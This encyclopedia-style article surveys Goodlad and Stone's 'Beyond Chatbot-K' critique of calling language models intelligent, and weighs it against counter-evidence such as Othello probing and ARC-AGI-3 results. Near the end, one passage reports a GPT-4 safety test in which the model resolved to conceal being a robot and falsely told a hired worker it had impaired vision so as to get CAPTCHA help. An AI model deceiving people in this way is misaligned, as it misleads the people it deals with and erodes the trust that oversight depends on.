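# Goodlad and Stone's "Beyond Chatbot-K" and the Critique of Language Models as General Intelligence

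## The essay, its authors and its title

"Beyond Chatbot-K" is a 2024 essay by the literary scholar Lauren M. E. Goodlad and the computer scientist Matthew Stone, both of Rutgers University. It introduces a special issue of *Critical AI*, an academic journal that Goodlad edits, on large language models (LLMs), the statistical models of text behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Goodlad and Stone edited the issue, which appeared in two parts, in April and October 2024. Their essay belongs to a body of AI ethics criticism which holds that these models are not a step towards general intelligence, and that calling them one serves the companies that sell them. The models have since become far more capable, and people still disagree about what that shows.

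The title appears in several forms. Goodlad and Stoerger (2023), in *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, a guide for university teachers that colleagues have kept updating, list the essay as "Beyond Chatbot-K: On Large Language Models, 'Generative AI,' and the Rise of Chatbots; An Introduction". They give the special issue nearly the same title, without the "On" or the quotation marks around "generative AI". Goodlad has since called "Beyond Chatbot-K" the issue's subtitle. The guide refers readers to the essay for a more comprehensive survey of generative AI's harms than its own list of bias, copyright infringement, energy use, exploited labour and misinformation. It also refers them to the essay on artificial general intelligence, which it describes as a poorly defined concept, useful for marketing and bound up with the history of eugenics.

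### Goodlad and Stone

Goodlad is Distinguished Professor of English and Comparative Literature at Rutgers and specialises in Victorian literature. The RAD Collaboratory, the university's centre for AI and data science, also lists her as chair of Rutgers's Critical AI initiative. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, a University of California Press interview of 12 August 2026, she explains how her field relates to AI. The nineteenth century produced the statistical measurement of human characteristics, including eugenicists' attempts to measure and rank intelligence. It also produced monopolies in railways, oil and steel, which legislators eventually curbed, and the speculative bubbles familiar from Dickens and Trollope. Goodlad sees today's AI industry as a continuation of that history, with "AI" as a new manifest destiny.

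Stone comes from computer science, the field that built language models. An earlier version of the teaching guide, Rutgers University's *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, lists him as professor of computer science, and Duke University Press's *Critical AI* page lists him as the journal's associate editor for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he recorded a "whirlwind tutorial" on language models for humanities scholars at a workshop on the ethics of data curation, which Rutgers ran with the Australian National University.

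Goodlad says in the interview that few literary critics know natural language processing or computational linguistics, and that this leaves them open to hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money, users or political favour. Stone can supply the knowledge they lack, which is one reason such a partnership is useful. In a history of chatbots published in 2024, Stone, Goodlad and the research engineer Mark Sammons trace the GPT design (the "generative pretrained transformer" that gives OpenAI's models their name) to "probabilistic scorers", components for transcription and translation software that judged which of several candidate sentences was the most likely. A critic trained only in literature would have had trouble making this claim about engineering. The claim leaves open how far the technology has outgrown its first purpose.

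The journal also mixes disciplines. Its associate editors include the linguist Emily M. Bender and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Deborah Raji, all prominent critics of companies' claims about AI.

### Language models, chatbots and general intelligence

An LLM predicts the next word of a text, or more exactly the next word fragment. *Generative AI in Undergraduate Information Technology Education* (2023) uses the example "The book is on the". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and "table" and "bookshelf" receive high probabilities. In symbols, the model estimates P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of each word given all the words before it. Developers train it on text mostly collected from the internet. Goodlad says the training data would take one person about 20,000 years to read. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction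 with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers inside it, to make that word more probable. To write, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can produce different answers.

A chatbot is a program that presents a model's output as one side of a conversation. Chatbots are much older than LLMs. *Generative AI* (2023), a paper on the technology's uses in education, dates the first one, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, to 1964–66 at MIT. OpenAI turned a GPT model into ChatGPT by combining supervised learning, reinforcement learning and manual adjustment by engineers, according to *On Augmenting Scenario-Based Modeling with Generative AI* (2024). In the supervised stage, people write good answers and the model trains to imitate them. In the reinforcement stage, people compare answers, and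 training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Much of this work falls to data workers, who label, rate and correct training material and are often poorly paid. More recent models go through a good deal more reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The difference between model and chatbot matters to the critics because it shows that someone chose the conversational form. Goodlad and Stoerger, relying on the history by Stone, Goodlad and Sammons, hold that OpenAI abandoned decades of good practice in natural language processing when it released systems that refer to themselves as "I". Such systems invite the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a conversing program with understanding. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) extends the point to design, proposing more systems that do not converse and chatbots that give users more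 control.

"Generative AI" is the industry's name for systems that produce text, images or sound. Hall and Hawes (2024) explain in *Large Language Models* that models for pictures, sound and video do something similar to what LLMs do with text. Goodlad and Stone put the phrase "generative AI" in quotation marks. Their journal's instructions allow contributors to do the same with "AI", because it covers many different technologies and has become a marketing term. In the 2026 interview, Goodlad goes further and says that "AI" today does not name a specific technology. The term did not begin in marketing, however, since researchers have used it for their field since the 1950s, as Goodlad notes in her own teaching guide.

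Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but companies and researchers define it differently. OpenAI defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and in a February 2023 statement on planning for AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In November 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. They placed ChatGPT at the lowest level of AGI, "emerging".

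Whether a machine counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. The charter's test is economic, so a system could pass it without understanding anything. On the DeepMind scale, a 2023 chatbot already counts as a weak form of AGI, so calling it a step towards a stronger form is nearly true by definition. Someone who takes AGI to mean a mind like a person's will find that claim doubtful or false. The complaint that AGI is poorly defined is therefore partly justified, especially against OpenAI, which has used two definitions that do not match. It is weaker against Morris and colleagues, who devised their scale because they too found the existing usage vague.

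### Why "Chatbot-K"

Goodlad says in the University of California Press interview that she and Stone chose the title because technology companies "mythologize version numbers to create an aura of inexorable progress". OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Goodlad and Stone expected GPT-5 to come out soon after the issue did.

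She does not explain the letter K there. Judging from her remark about numbering, it most likely stands for any version number, as k often stands for an unspecified whole number in mathematics. "Beyond Chatbot-K" would then mean looking past whichever release is the latest.

The editors guessed wrong about the timing. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, sixteen months after the first part of the issue, and Goodlad counts it among OpenAI's least impressive launches. The reasoning behind the title does not depend on that guess. Companies choose their own version numbers, so only tests of a model can settle whether a higher number reflects a real improvement. But in choosing the title, Goodlad and Stone committed themselves to the view that their analysis will still hold after the next release, whatever it can do. Goodlad still held that view in August 2026, when she said there was hardly a sentence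 in the whole special issue that she would not firmly stand behind.

### From ChatGPT to the special issue

Goodlad and Stone prepared the issue in the year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Its underlying model was not wholly new, but the literary scholar Aarthi Vadde (2024) recalls in *Inside and outside the Language Machines* that ChatGPT reached the public in a way its predecessor GPT-3 had not. She read many press articles about journalists' uncanny conversations with it and about whether the college essay was dead.

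*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became an object of hype, opens with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In his February 2023 statement on AGI, Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the "most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". OpenAI's product at the time was a three-month-old chatbot, and much of the critics' suspicion of AGI talk comes from the gap between that product and Altman's prediction. By February 2024, investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, and Microsoft had invested billions in exchange for a 49% stake.

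Goodlad was less hostile to the technology in these months than the word "critical" may suggest. In *Critical AI Literacy*, the slides for a July 2023 webinar, Goodlad (2023) describes it as "probabilistic mimicry" but expects students and teachers to find, in time, many good reasons to use some chatbots for the tasks at which they excel. She adds that college writing is not one of those tasks, because its purpose is to teach research and critical thinking.

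She was working in critical AI studies, a field that had only just acquired its name and institutions. It covers research on the history, language, economics and politics of AI, largely in the humanities and social sciences. Raley and Rhee (2023), in the introduction to *Critical AI*, cite Adrian Mackenzie's *Machine Learners* (2017) as a relatively early example of academic work that examines machine learning in technical detail. Another point of reference was the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, in which Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

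Raley and Rhee were introducing *Critical AI*, a special issue that the long-established literary journal American Literature published in June 2023 with the subtitle "A Field in Formation". Its nineteen contributors wrote on subjects from poetics and race to warfare and teaching. Raley and Rhee set out to demystify AI and to counter its image as a marvellous and impenetrable black box. The journal *Critical AI* is separate, though it shares the special issue's name and publisher, Duke University Press. Its first issue, a double issue, appeared in October 2023 with an introduction by Goodlad called "Humanities in the Loop". "Beyond Chatbot-K" opened the journal's second volume in April 2024. That same month, the internet-studies journal First Monday published its own special issue, *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf.

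Some contributions to the Goodlad and Stone issue appeared well before April 2024. Kathryn Conrad, a professor of English at the University of Kansas, wrote a proposal for an AI bill of rights in education, which the editors posted on the journal's blog on 17 July 2023. eCampus News' *Author outlines a 'Bill of Rights' for AI in education* (2023) reported on it that September. *A Blueprint For An AI Bill of Rights For Education* (Conrad, 2023) adapts to the classroom a set of principles from the Biden administration that are no longer in force. Conrad argues for lasting rules that put the needs of individuals and the public first, and proposes rights for teachers and students. A task force of educators cites her proposal in the EngageAI Institute's *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators* (2024).

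*Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice*, by Wallace and Peeler, starts from Deep Nostalgia, a feature launched in early 2021 by the genealogy website MyHeritage and the Israeli company D-ID. It animates the faces in old photographs so that dead relatives and historical figures appear to smile, blink and look sideways. Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and guided others to freedom. Goodlad and Stoerger cite the essay when discussing chatbots that impersonate historical figures, as part of a growing market for artificial characters and companions. Deep Nostalgia is not a language model, so its presence in an issue on LLMs shows how broadly the editors defined their subject.

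The October 2024 part covered research and work. Leslie Allison and Tiffany DeRewal examined generative AI as a replacement for the search engine. They argued that it makes trustworthy sources harder to find and harder to recognize. Elizabeth Losh wrote about the people who deal with the systems' faults after companies release the systems, including teachers, librarians, students and the parents of schoolchildren.

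## Goodlad and Stone's case against calling language models intelligent

Goodlad and Stone make their case in the essay, the history of chatbots and the Rutgers teaching guide, and Goodlad has since added a theory of language in pieces of her own. Their argument begins with what engineers originally built language models to do.

### From scoring sentences to writing them

Early language models scored text that another program had proposed rather than writing their own, as Stone, Goodlad and Sammons's term "probabilistic scorers" implies. In the lecture slides *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) traces these models to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. The earliest ones counted how often a word followed the one or two words before it. Engineers used such models in transcription and translation, and to rank possible corrections of a misspelling.

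Suppose a transcription program has to choose between "wreck a nice beach" and "recognize speech", which sound nearly alike. One component estimates how well each phrase fits the audio. The language model ignores the audio and estimates how likely each phrase is in English. The program then multiplies the two numbers, which are invented here:

| Candidate | Fit with the audio | Language model's score | Product |
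|---|---|---|---|
| "wreck a nice beach" | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| "recognize speech" | 0.4 | 0.0009 | 0.00036 |

The program would have chosen "wreck a nice beach" from the audio alone. With the language model, it chooses "recognize speech", which scores about seven times higher. It multiplies the two probabilities because, by Bayes's theorem, P(words | audio) is proportional to P(audio | words) × P(words). *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) gives the equivalent formula for machine translation, with the foreign sentence in place of the audio.

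The same model can both score phrases and generate text. It scores a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If "recognize" has a probability of 0.003 as the first word, and "speech" has a probability of 0.3 after "recognize", the phrase scores 0.003 × 0.3 = 0.0009. Bender describes generative AI as a ranking system turned inside out. To generate text, the program gives the model "recognize" instead of candidate phrases, then picks the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, so it picks "speech" about three times in ten.

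Stone, Goodlad and Sammons also explain how GPT differs from earlier methods, which represented each word as a list of numbers and captured similarities between individual words. GPT uses a design called the transformer, which works across whole sequences and, in their account, offers "statistical proxies" for grammar.

The history is sound for language models in general and for the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 as a translation system. It fits GPT less well, because OpenAI presented the first GPT in 2018 as a way to do better at tasks such as answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even so, the history shows that the basic training method rewards likely text, with no separate reward for truth or understanding. A claim that the models are truthful or understand what they write therefore needs evidence from their behavior.

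### Form and meaning

The central argument is that the training text contains the letters people wrote but not the ideas they had in mind. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure divided a linguistic sign into a signifier, the sound or written form, and a signified, the concept that goes with it. The letters of "tree" are a signifier, and the idea of a tree is the signified. In her interview with the University of California Press, Goodlad says that language models train on signifiers and not on signs.

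Saussure also separated *langue*, the system of a language, from *parole*, people's actual use of it. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad rejects the idea, which might appeal to literary critics, that an LLM is *langue* made real, a system of relations between words with no speaker. She thinks LLMs are closer to the linguist Zellig Harris's "distributional hypothesis", that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. She also thinks the models lack *parole*. Here she relies on the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who holds that using language means acting so that other people recognise what one means. Her preferred term is Jacques Derrida's *vouloir-dire*, ordinary French for "to mean" and literally "to want to say".

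Goodlad also draws on the stochastic parrots paper, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that human readers supply the coherence they find in a model's text. Most of that paper covers other topics, including energy use, bias and datasets too large to document. The fuller argument about meaning comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, which Bender summarises in her slides. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, represented as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what someone intends to communicate by it. Understanding e means working out i from e and its context, but a model trained on text alone receives only the e's.

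In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people, A and B, exchange messages by cable, and an octopus taps the line. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to start answering A in B's place. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, "Cool idea! Great job!" is a good enough reply. Then a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender also cites evidence that babies do not learn a language from television or radio alone, and that they learn words faster when they and a caregiver attend to the same thing.

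The bear example is a prediction about behaviour, and it has not held up well, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. A defender can reply that people who knew about bears wrote the training text, but the octopus also had human messages to learn from. The premise that models learn from text alone has weakened too, because Goodlad and Stoerger themselves note that training data now include images, and a photograph of a bear is something outside language. Goodlad's version of the argument is harder to refute, because no number of photographs gives a model a desire to communicate. But it also depends more on its definition, and a reader who thinks that understanding does not require such a desire has no reason to accept it.

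### "Learning", "reasoning" and "hallucination"

Researchers have long described their programs with words for mental activity. In their guide, Stone, Goodlad and Sammons hold that engineers in the era of Apple's Siri knew that "reasoning" and "learning from experience" stood for computational proxies for human faculties. A machine's "experience" was new data, and its "learning" was the statistical adjustment of a model to those data. The engineers seldom explained this because their colleagues already knew it, and the public later met the same words without an explanation.

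Researchers shared the public's confusion. Bender quotes the Google researchers behind BERT, an influential 2018 model, who wrote of training "a model that understands sentence relationships". To do this, they had the model guess whether one sentence had really followed another in the source text. Bender also objects to the term "neural network", because these networks are mathematical constructions loosely based on what scientists knew about neurons in the 1940s.

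"Hallucination", the industry's word for a chatbot's fabrications, implies a mind that normally perceives the world correctly. Goodlad and Stoerger prefer to call these outputs bad predictions, which is an improvement but not quite right, as their own example shows. In May 2024 Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary above search results, called Barack Obama the first Muslim president of the United States. They suggest that the claim probably came from conspiracy theories in the training data. If so, the model had predicted its training text rather well, but that text was false.

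In the University of California Press interview, Goodlad extends the criticism to "reasoning" models, which she describes as using more computation to compare possible outputs. She leaves out the reinforcement learning that rewards such models for working through a problem to a correct answer. Whether these models reason depends on whether "reasoning" means a procedure or something a conscious person does. Borrowed words are not always misleading, since computers have had "memory" for decades and few people think they remember things as humans do. The argument about vocabulary shows that a label is not evidence of a mental faculty, but whether models have the faculty has to be investigated by other means.

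### The chatbot as a design choice

Bender (2024), in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, attributes the appearance of understanding to four factors. The model supplies likely words. Developers tune the system towards answers that human raters score highly. The chat window makes the model's words look like a turn in a conversation. Readers then reflexively make sense of the text by imagining a mind behind it.

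Weizenbaum observed the last of these in the 1960s. His best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and people confided in it even when they knew it was a simple program. He was disturbed to find that short exposure could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as quoted in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*

Goodlad and Stoerger hold that researchers heeded this lesson from the 1960s until about 2012, and that companies now set out to trigger the ELIZA effect and profit from it. They cite "Sky", a flirtatious voice that OpenAI offered in May 2024 and suspended after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers. The older practice had drawbacks. According to Bender, traditional chatbots matched a fixed range of requests to specific actions, so users could tell what the system was for,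 but extending one was slow and the results were brittle. Siri was also calling itself "I" in 2011, eleven years before ChatGPT, which complicates the charge that OpenAI abandoned the practice.

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026, gives the argument its current form. Three of its four authors work at technology companies. The paper focuses less on whether users believe in a machine mind than on the authority they grant to its answers. A search engine returns a list of sources to compare, while a chatbot usually returns one answer without showing the choices behind it. The polite question-and-answer format gives users little hint that they might dispute that answer, and footnotes can make this worse by suggesting that somebody has already checked it. People treat the output as the work of a competent speaker even when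 they know it is automated.

Goodlad and Stone also cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, who asked models from several companies for a metaphor for time. Every model gave one of the same two answers. Goodlad and Stone argue that the illusion of authority leads to heavier use, which attracts investment, which further entrenches the chatbot. They base this argument on other people's research and do not test it as a whole.

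Dingemanse (2026), in *Interactional foundations for critical AI literacies*, compares chatbots with divination and horoscopes, in which people also find sense in what a procedure produces. Dingemanse argues that fluent output, overconfidence and interactive design make LLMs irresistible to researchers as well as lay people. If so, a researcher who finds a chatbot intelligent after an afternoon of use has poor evidence that it is. This reasoning does not apply to tests with checkable answers, such as whether a program runs.

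### Data workers

Goodlad argues that because language models train on signifiers alone, without meaning, companies need large numbers of people to correct their output. Goodlad and Stoerger put the number in the millions. In their view, this work creates the illusion of automated intelligence, and what companies present as the approach of AGI depends on a growing human underclass. Bender lists exploitative labour among the things that she and her co-authors did not foresee or notice when they wrote the stochastic parrots paper in 2021.

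The labour is real, and companies seldom mention it when they advertise. But calling the system's intelligence an "illusion" is a stronger claim. The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine of the eighteenth century, could not have made a move without the chess master hidden inside it. Data workers, by contrast, do most of their work before a chatbot reaches the public. When someone asks it a new question, the system normally has to produce an answer that no worker wrote. Human intelligence also depends on human teaching. The workers' contribution is therefore a strong reason to pay and credit them, but a weaker reason to deny that the finished system can do what it appears to do.

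### Who profits from the word "intelligence"

Finally, Goodlad addresses motive by describing a "data positivism" in the industry, the belief that more data make findings more certain, whatever errors and exclusions the data contain. She sees it in predictions of AGI that appeal to scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers add data, computing power and adjustable weights. She calls these laws pseudo-scientific. That description is too harsh for the measurements, which researchers have repeated many times, but fair for some of the conclusions people draw from them. Researchers can use a scaling law to forecast how well a model will predict text, but they need a further argument to conclude that it will reach human-level intelligence. Goodlad also connects data positivism with what she and Stone have called the "myth of frictionless knowing", in which people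 mistake faster output for the effort that thinking and learning require.

The most detailed evidence on how the framing spread comes from Bareis, who studied three kinds of material from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, using archived copies to see how they had changed, and read posts, blogs and interviews by 17 prominent technology figures, mostly executives and investors but also scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. Bareis also searched the New York Times and narrowed 866 results to 86 articles.

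Bareis finds four elements in the hype:

- **Strategic ignorance.** Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's landing page invited users to "Ask me anything" when the program could not yet look anything up.
- **The weird and eerie.** Journalists publicised unsettling conversations, above all the one in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife.
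- **The battle.** Coverage turned competition between companies into a spectacle.
- **Crossing the line of the normal.** Public figures spoke of salvation or catastrophe, as in the 2023 open letters that called for a pause in development and warned of extinction.

Corporate salesmanship doesn't explain all of the details. The newspaper used the language of battle more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the word "race" worried him. The landing pages of Gemini, watsonx and Le Chat were fairly sober. Bareis therefore spreads the blame among companies, journalists, politicians and the audience.

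Bareis interpreted the texts without counting how often each theme appears, so another reader might sort them differently. The list of people is not exhaustive, and the press sample comes from one American newspaper. Bareis acknowledges that the study lacks data on investment and share prices, without which nobody can tell how much money the hype brought in. Bareis also adopts Bender and colleagues' premise that LLMs do not understand their output, so the study is not independent evidence for it.

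### Understanding, capability and marketing

Goodlad and Stone's case combines three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. One is that language models do not understand language. This claim rests mainly on the argument about form and meaning. No exam result could refute it under Goodlad's definition of understanding, because a system can pass an exam without having anything it wants to say. People who define understanding as the ability to use information correctly will dispute her definition before they dispute any facts.

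Another claim, which Goodlad made in August 2026, is that models can rarely replace the workers they are supposed to replace, however large the budget. This is a factual claim about particular systems at a particular time, and employers and researchers can check it. The critics sometimes infer such limits from the models' lack of understanding. Goodlad and Stoerger, for example, argue that because models mimic patterns, they cannot ensure that what they produce is true. This inference needs more support than they give it, since a pocket calculator is extremely reliable even though it understands nothing.

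Goodlad and Stone claim that companies gain by marketing their products as intelligent. The evidence for this is good, at least in OpenAI's case, but the claim would be just as true if the products were intelligent. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, but only a trial can show whether it does. OpenAI could therefore still build AGI, as its charter defines it, even if Goodlad and Stone are right about both understanding and marketing.

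## The case that language models are a form of general intelligence, and the evidence

The best-known early statement of the opposing case is "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", published in March 2023 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and the researchers had tested an early version of GPT-4. They gave it problems from mathematics, medicine, law and psychology, along with odd requests that its training text was unlikely to cover, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. The paper was mostly a collection of striking examples, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments because OpenAI never released that version of the model.

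*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature, argues that AGI has already arrived, without the qualifier "incomplete". Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. According to Johnson's article for the university, they begin by rejecting requirements that no person meets. Nobody is free of error or competent at everything, so they don't require a machine to be. They also don't require it to work like a brain or outperform people.

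They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve.

Chen and three colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on the same kind of evidence. They answer the objection that chatbots invent facts by noting that humans have false memories, and the objection that chatbots have no bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking's case shows that intelligence does not require much movement, but it shows less about perception, since he had seen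 and heard the world like anyone else. They also complain that industry leaders confuse intelligence with profitability, which would also fit Goodlad and Stone's critique.

Exam results are evidence of a person's general ability because human abilities tend to go together. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI abilities don't go together in this way, so a model may do brilliantly on one problem and fail on a similar one. She adds that exams for people are written on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues in Gary Marcus's newsletter, also objects that benchmarks measure specific capabilities under controlled conditions. To answer these objections, defenders of the argument from tiers need evidence from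 unfamiliar tasks or from the models' internal workings.

### Does training on text rule out understanding?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that stored a good answer to every question anyone might ask. It would converse perfectly by looking up replies, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat Blockhead as the default explanation of how LLMs perform, because networks of this kind can memorise millions of arbitrary answers and LLMs sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. They then ask whether the evidence refutes this explanation.

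They reject what they call the "Redescription Fallacy", the argument that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its workings can also be described in simpler terms, such as "next-word prediction". By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers striking strings. To make the argument valid, a critic would have to show that no system of that kind can have the capacity, however it is organised.

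The fallacy matters here because a training objective specifies what a model must get right, but not how. If the training text contains many multiplications, a model can lower its prediction error by memorising them. But it will do better on new ones if it develops a procedure for multiplying, even though no one rewards that procedure directly. Stone, Goodlad and Sammons's history of "probabilistic scorers" therefore cannot by itself show what the models have learned, because it only explains what developers train them to do.

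Researchers can test for memorisation by withholding some combinations of words from a network's training. In an experiment called SCAN, a network learns to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (JUMP JUMP), and is then tested on new combinations of familiar words. Early networks often failed, but many transformers have since scored well or perfectly, some after changes to their design or training data. A lookup table of the training examples could not have done this, because it would not contain the new combinations.

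In a better-known experiment, described in "Emergent World Representations" (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues examined a model's internal activity. They trained a small GPT on millions of games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. The model received only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board, yet the moves it proposed were almost always legal. The researchers then trained a second program, a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when they used the same method on an untrained model. Finally, they altered the internal activity to flip a disc in the model's representation of the board. The model's proposed moves changed to suit the altered board, so it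 was using this representation to choose moves.

A list of Othello moves is pure form, like the messages that reach Bender and Koller's octopus. The model was never shown the board, but it built a usable representation of it from the moves. This refutes the general claim that training on form can yield only patterns of form. A defender of the octopus argument can reasonably reply that the moves fully determine the state of an Othello board, whereas nothing in the word "bear" determines what a bear is. The experiment also used a small model and an artificial world with exact rules.

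A further difficulty is reference, the link between a word and a thing. Many philosophers hold that people can refer to things they have never encountered because they inherit words from others who have. Millière and Buckner report the argument that LLMs might inherit reference from their training text in the same way. But Hilary Putnam, one of the philosophers behind this theory, also required speakers to intend to refer to the same stuff as others do. So the question is again whether LLMs have Goodlad's *vouloir-dire*, the desire to say something.

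### Stone on meaning without minds

On this question Stone has taken a position different from that of the stochastic parrots paper. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They set out three propositions that cannot all hold:

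1. What chatbots output is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Bender and colleagues give up the first. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give up the third, and regard ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić give up the second, citing evidence from human speech. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The sentence is false, although the speaker never intended to say anything about rats. A sentence must mean something to be false, so its meaning does not depend on what the speaker had in mind.

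They argue that it matters instead whether the speaker or machine selects real words, whose meaning is fixed by convention and history of use. Their example is "racket", which is two English words, one for sports equipment and one for a noise. During training, the model comes to represent some occurrences of "racket" in ways that predict "tennis" and "serve", and others in ways that predict "din" and "banging". When the model later generates "racket", it is using one word or the other. They compare this with a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

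This conflicts with part of Goodlad's account, because if Stone and Stojnić are right, a model's output consists of meaningful signs even if nobody meant anything by them. But the disagreement is limited. Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, and they leave aside whether Claude itself means what it outputs. They also call meaning "a low bar", which a simple program that stitched together retrieved sentences could clear. Their paper therefore does not support the claim that chatbots have minds.

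Their position also helps critics. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it had read "every word" of her essays, and it quoted lines she had not written. Critics who want to call such statements untrue need the first proposition as much as the chatbot's admirers do, because output without meaning cannot be false.

Whether models understand language, as opposed to producing meaningful sentences, depends on what "understand" means. If it means using and interpreting words correctly, experiments can settle the question. To show that models understand in this sense, researchers would have to find that large current models have internal representations of ordinary things, and that these representations produce correct answers in unfamiliar situations, as the Othello model's representation of the board did. If models succeeded only when they could have memorised the answers, that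 would support the critics.

If understanding requires a desire to communicate, the relevant evidence is about goals. Millière and Buckner describe communicative intentions as stable, consistent with an agent's other aims, and often part of longer plans. In 2024 they thought LLMs lacked the necessary long-term planning, though they noted a GPT-4 safety test that complicated this view. In the test, the model sought a hired worker's help with a CAPTCHA. It wrote privately that it should hide being a robot, then told the worker that it had impaired vision. Models that can run for longer have since weakened the point about planning. Evidence that a model's goals stay the same however users prompt it would weaken the rest of the objection, but it would not persuade readers who think only embodied, social beings can mean anything.

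### Unfamiliar games and a famous theorem

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the clearest numbers on unfamiliar tasks. The test is a set of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a few controls but no instructions or stated goal, and has to discover by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. The designers left out language, numbers and cultural symbols, and they keep the games used for official scoring private. Human testers solved every game, and scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

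| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models then available | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures are ARC Prize's, as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted them that month in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". In the standard setup, the model keeps between turns only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, while its adapted score stayed above 96%. This suggests that Astra's main weakness in the standard setup was keeping track of what it had worked out.

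ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In its notes, it used its own compact code for objects, rules and unfinished plans. Marcus, a long-standing sceptic, granted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it builds symbolic models of the games, and asked how robust the ability is.

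Training on similar games may account for some of the improvement. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' number codes for colours although the prompt had not mentioned them. But each new game has to differ from existing ones, and a model that works out unfamiliar rules in fewer moves than most people is doing more than retrieving stored answers. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and definite endings. OpenAI, however, declared the AGI era because of the 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This bears out Goodlad and Stone's claim about marketing, even though the progress was real.

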